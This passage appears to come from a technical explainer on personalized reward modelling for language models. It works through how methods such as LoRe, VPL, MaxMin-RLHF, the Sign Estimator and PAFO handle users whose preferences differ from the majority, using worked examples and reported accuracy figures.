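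*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) builds each user's prior as a weighted mixture of the estimates for other users, with weights learned separately for each user. In principle, L's prior could then come mainly from the few people who share L's taste.

### Criteria that the shared part never learns

A better prior can't help if the shared features leave out what a user cares about. Suppose 2% of users rely on screen readers, which read text aloud, and strongly prefer answers without tables. Let $y$ and $y'$ be two answers that differ only in that $y'$ uses a table. If the shared network hasn't learned to score tables, then $\phi(x,y) = \phi(x,y')$, and for any weights $w$

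$$w \cdot [\phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')] = 0$$

The model therefore gives each answer a probability of 0.5 for every possible user, however many choices a screen-reader user makes.

One reason for such a gap is that the raters may not include anyone with the preference. With 40 raters drawn at random, the chance of having no screen-reader user is $0.98^{40}$, or about 45%. With 200 raters, it is about 2%.

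Even with the right raters, training may fail to capture the criterion. In a low-rank approximation, how much a criterion improves the fit depends roughly on the average of its squared weights across raters. If 2% of raters have a weight of 3 on avoiding tables, that average is $0.02 \times 9 = 0.18$. If 60% have a weight of 1 on warmth, it is 0.6. A model that can represent only one of these criteria will learn warmth, although the people who need answers without tables care three times as much. Bose and colleagues average the loss within each rater before summing across raters, which stops the most prolific raters from dominating LoRe's training but doesn't help with a preference that few raters hold.

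A system can also have a component for individual preferences and not use it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this in VPL, which uses an encoder to turn a user's past choices into a vector. For each user, they invented an opposite user with every choice reversed. On a simple dataset about pets, the encoder built on Llama-3.1-8B gave each user and their opposite the same vector, so the model would have treated people with opposite tastes identically. They attribute this to noisy data and to a reward model powerful enough to fit the choices without the user's vector. Training the encoder to give opposite users opposite vectors made the problem less common.

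### How varied the raters must be

Kang's theorem about user diversity makes the need for varied raters precise. Let $g$ be the error in the learned features, meaning the learned scores of a response minus the true ones. For a user with weights $w$, the error changes the reward by $w \cdot g$. The average squared change across users is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot g)^2\big] = g^\top G\, g, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[w w^\top\big]$$

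If this is zero, the error doesn't affect anyone's choices, so no amount of data from these users will reveal it.

Suppose every rater's weights on detail and warmth are proportional to (1, 0.5), like user D's. An error of (1, −2) then changes D's reward by $1 - 1 = 0$. But it changes the reward of user E, whose weights are (0.2, 1.3), by $0.2 - 2.6 = -2.4$. The system can detect the error only if some raters have weights like E's.

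Kang doesn't require the data to reveal every error, only those that would change someone's best answer. Let $Q(r)$ be the set of wrong models whose user weights are all within $r$ of the true ones but whose recommendations are worse by at least a fixed amount. The condition is

$$\liminf_{r \to 0}\; \inf_{q \in Q(r)} \mathbb{E}\big[g_q^\top G\, g_q\big] > 0$$

where $g_q$ is model $q$'s error in the features and the expectation runs over questions and answers. In words, a model that gives bad recommendations must also predict some users' choices noticeably worse, even when its user weights are almost right. This has to hold whichever model in the class is the true one. It is enough for $G$ to have full rank, which means that the users' weights together span every direction.

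When the condition holds, the total loss from poor recommendations stays bounded. Otherwise, the worst-case loss after $T$ rounds is at least a constant times $\log T$.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will learn a rare preference soon, even when the condition holds. One user in a hundred who cares about tables can be enough to satisfy the condition, but $g^\top G\,g$ is then only a hundredth of what it would be if everybody cared as much. Kang's bound on the total loss includes a waiting time proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ reflects how much worse a wrong model fits the choices. If $\gamma$ shrinks in proportion to the minority's share of users, a drop from 10% to 1% makes the waiting time in the bound about a hundred times longer. The real wait may be much shorter.

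The theorem also assumes a fixed set of users and a model with enough features. It gives no guarantee to a screen-reader user who arrives after training if none of the raters cared about tables.

### Reversing a feature

L's preference is easier to represent than the screen-reader user's because it is the reverse of a common one. If weights can be negative, the system can learn a feature for detail from the majority and give L a weight of −1 on it.

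LoRe's non-negative weights rule this out. Let $\Delta_k$ be the difference between two responses on feature $k$. Because the weights also sum to one, a user's difference in reward is a weighted average of the $\Delta_k$, so

$$\min_k \Delta_k \;\le\; \sum_k w_k \Delta_k \;\le\; \max_k \Delta_k$$

If every feature scores the longer response higher, LoRe predicts that every user will prefer it. With only one feature, every user's weight must be 1, which is why LoRe did no better than chance in Eldagla and colleagues' one-feature test.

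A separate brevity feature solves this problem, because a user with weight $w$ on detail and $1-w$ on brevity has a net weight of $2w - 1$ on detail, which is negative when $w < 1/2$. But the model has to learn the brevity feature from the choices of the 10% who want it. If there are too few of these users, the model may not learn the feature, just as it may not learn one for tables.

### One policy for everybody

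Sometimes a developer has to choose one behaviour for everyone, such as a default for new users. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a single ordinary reward model on the pooled choices of two groups of simulated users with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted 70% of one group's choices and 67% of the other's. When the first group was outnumbered two to one, accuracy for that group fell to 49%, and at ten to one it was 42%. Accuracy for the larger group rose to 72%.

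Their alternative is to train the assistant for whichever group it serves worst:

$$\max_\pi \min_u F_u(\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the assistant's policy and $F_u(\pi)$ is its average reward for group $u$. (The full objective also penalizes moving too far from the original model.) The system finds the groups by assigning each user to whichever of several reward models best predicts that user's choices, retraining each model on its own users, and repeating. It then trains the assistant, checking at every step which group is worst off and adjusting the policy to raise that group's reward.

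In the first MaxMin-RLHF experiment, 80% of users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced long positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short positive ones. This was an easy case because neither group minded what the other wanted.

In tests with a larger model, MaxMin-RLHF's answers for the smaller group beat the original model's answers 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 45% to 46% for a single reward trained on a ten-to-one mix of users. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned its groups from an even mix. Against a single reward also trained on an even mix, its advantage for the same group was only 2 to 8 points, and with 50 test prompts, gaps that small could be due to chance.

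When preferences conflict directly, protecting the worst-off group greatly reduces the average benefit to users. Suppose the assistant gives a detailed answer with probability $p$, and a user gains 1 from the preferred length and loses 1 from the other. The majority gets $2p - 1$ on average and L's group gets $1 - 2p$. MaxMin-RLHF would set $p = 0.5$, which leaves everyone at 0. Always giving detailed answers would leave L's group at −1 and the majority at +1, for an average of 0.8. A personalized assistant could give everyone 1. The max-min rule also protects groups equally regardless of size, so a tiny group that is hard to please could determine how the assistant treats everyone. A group that the clustering misses gets no protection.

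### The Sign Estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, aim for the highest average utility instead. They show that standard reward training can miss even this target because it gives less influence to people with strong preferences. If the differences in features between responses are normally distributed, the pooled weights point in the direction of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\omega(\beta)\,\beta\big], \qquad \omega(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma'(X \cdot \beta)\big]$$

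where $\beta$ is a person's weights and $X$ is the difference in features. The slope $\sigma'$ is largest when the person is undecided and close to zero when the choice is nearly certain.

For example, suppose half of users give detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 4, while the other half give them weights of 1 and −2. The average weight is 1 for each, so detail and warmth should count equally. If the two features vary independently and by the same amount, standard training gives detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of roughly 0.3, because it discounts the people who feel most strongly about warmth.

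The Sign Estimator changes only the training loss. It counts how many choices the model predicts wrongly and ignores how confident the model was. To see why this works, let $t$ be the difference in average utility between two responses and $\varepsilon$ a person's deviation from it. The share of people who choose the first response is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(t + \varepsilon)\big]$$

If the deviations $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ are equally likely, this share is one half when $t = 0$ and rises with $t$, so the more popular response is the one with the higher average utility. A model that predicts the popular response for every pair recovers the direction of the average weights, which is (1, 1) in the example.

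In a test with 200 simulated personas based on real survey respondents, the Sign Estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63° to 41°. Disagreements with the choices that maximize average utility fell from about 12% to 8%. The estimator also did better than the clustering method from MaxMin-RLHF. These figures measure agreement with the average persona, so they don't show how unusual personas fared.

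Symmetry is a strong assumption when a population contains a minority. In L's population, most people are 0.2 above the mean and a few are 1.8 below it. The Sign Estimator still finds the direction of the average there, but the average favours detail, so L still gets long answers. The estimator can also get the direction wrong when a minority feels strongly. Suppose 70% of people value an option 1 above the alternative and 30% value it 10 below. The average utility difference is $0.7 - 3 = -2.3$, but about 51% of choices favour the option, so the Sign Estimator picks it. Aouad and colleagues use a similar example to criticise standard training, but their own method doesn't fix the problem.

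### Error rates for minority users

Several recent measurements show that personalized models often fail to do better for minorities than a single policy. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni et al., 2026) measured accuracy separately for majority and minority users in two datasets. In Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of simulated users whose preferences have the least support from others. In DSP, it is three types of user, each making up 5% of the population. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly.

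| Reward model | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| P-RLHF, extra weight on minority | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| P-RLHF, further training on minority only | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
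| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

VPL and GPO, which infer a user's tastes from examples, did worse for the Personal-LLM minority than a model that treated all users alike. P-RLHF, which learns a vector for each user, did much better. Giving minority users extra weight in training helped them further, and the majority lost 2 points in one dataset and none in the other. Further training on minority users alone helped them most, but made results much worse for everyone else.

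PAFO trains a specialist model for each group and then trains one model to reproduce each specialist's judgments for that group. It needs group labels during training but not afterwards. PAFO had the highest minority accuracy of the models that also served the majority well, though its lead over simple reweighting is small. The minority figures for Personal-LLM are all multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests they are based on about 300 test choices, so a lead of 1.7 points may be due to chance. PAFO also leaves a 16-point accuracy gap between the two groups in that dataset.

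Oversampling minorities is therefore an easy first step, but a developer should use the oversampled data only to train the shared features, and should set the prior from the real population proportions. If half the sample consists of dissenters like L and the prior is set from that sample, the odds for each new user start at 1 to 1. After four answers, the system would get the sign wrong for 16% of the majority instead of 2%.

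Training a separate model for each user avoids pooling. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model did not preserve this user's preferences, P-RLHF partly preserved them, and a separate model did preserve them. But these models had far more data about each user than an assistant normally has. Fine-tuning on individual users' preferences also lowered scores on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%.

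There is some evidence on the other side. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports almost the same accuracy whether it counts every choice equally (65.3%) or every group of users equally (65.2%), so small groups did about as well as large ones. However, the system constructed these groups itself, and a small group doesn't necessarily disagree with the majority.

### Finding dissenters sooner

The system could also learn about L faster by offering responses that differ more on detail. If two responses differed by 3 instead of 1, L would pick the shorter one 95% of the time, and that choice is $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely from someone at −1 as from someone at +1. With the two-group prior, one such choice moves the estimate from +0.8 to −0.38 and a second moves it to −0.96, so two of these questions can move the estimate further than the eight earlier ones did.

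The evidence for choosing questions carefully is mixed. PReF needed far fewer questions when it did so, but Puech and colleagues found no significant benefit from planning ahead. Their system could only choose which tutors answered the student's own questions, and every poor answer counted as a loss. A system also can't design a comparison around a feature it doesn't have. To find out about the screen reader, it would have to ask an open question and store the reply as text.

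Another remedy is to predict a user's tastes from the groups they belong to. *PROPER* (2025) adds a group level between the population and the individual, so that in a simple version a user's weights are

$$w_i = \mu + \delta_{\text{group}(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\delta$ is the group's difference from the population average and $\varepsilon_i$ is the user's difference from the group. A user with few choices then shrinks toward similar people instead of toward everyone.

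Suppose a tenth of users are over 70, and 60% of that group prefer short answers. If L is over 70, the estimate after four answers averaging −1 improves from +0.10 to −0.83. But the other 40% want detail, and the system starts them at −0.2, so they get short answers because of their age. Four answers averaging +1 would correct this by raising the estimate to +0.66.

Younger people who prefer short answers also get worse estimates when the system uses age. In this example, 10% of the whole population prefers short answers, but only 4.4% of people under 70 do, so the system needs more evidence to infer that a younger user has this preference. After the same four answers, the estimate for a younger L is +0.49, which is further from the truth than the +0.10 the system would have reached without using age.

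Stereotyping can also limit what an assistant mentions. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with and without a user profile. Adding the profile cut the model's score for including useful options from 86.5 to 46.9. Across models, personalized answers omitted useful options and amplified social stereotypes. An older user who gets a short answer can ask for a longer one, but would find it much harder to ask for an option the assistant never mentioned.
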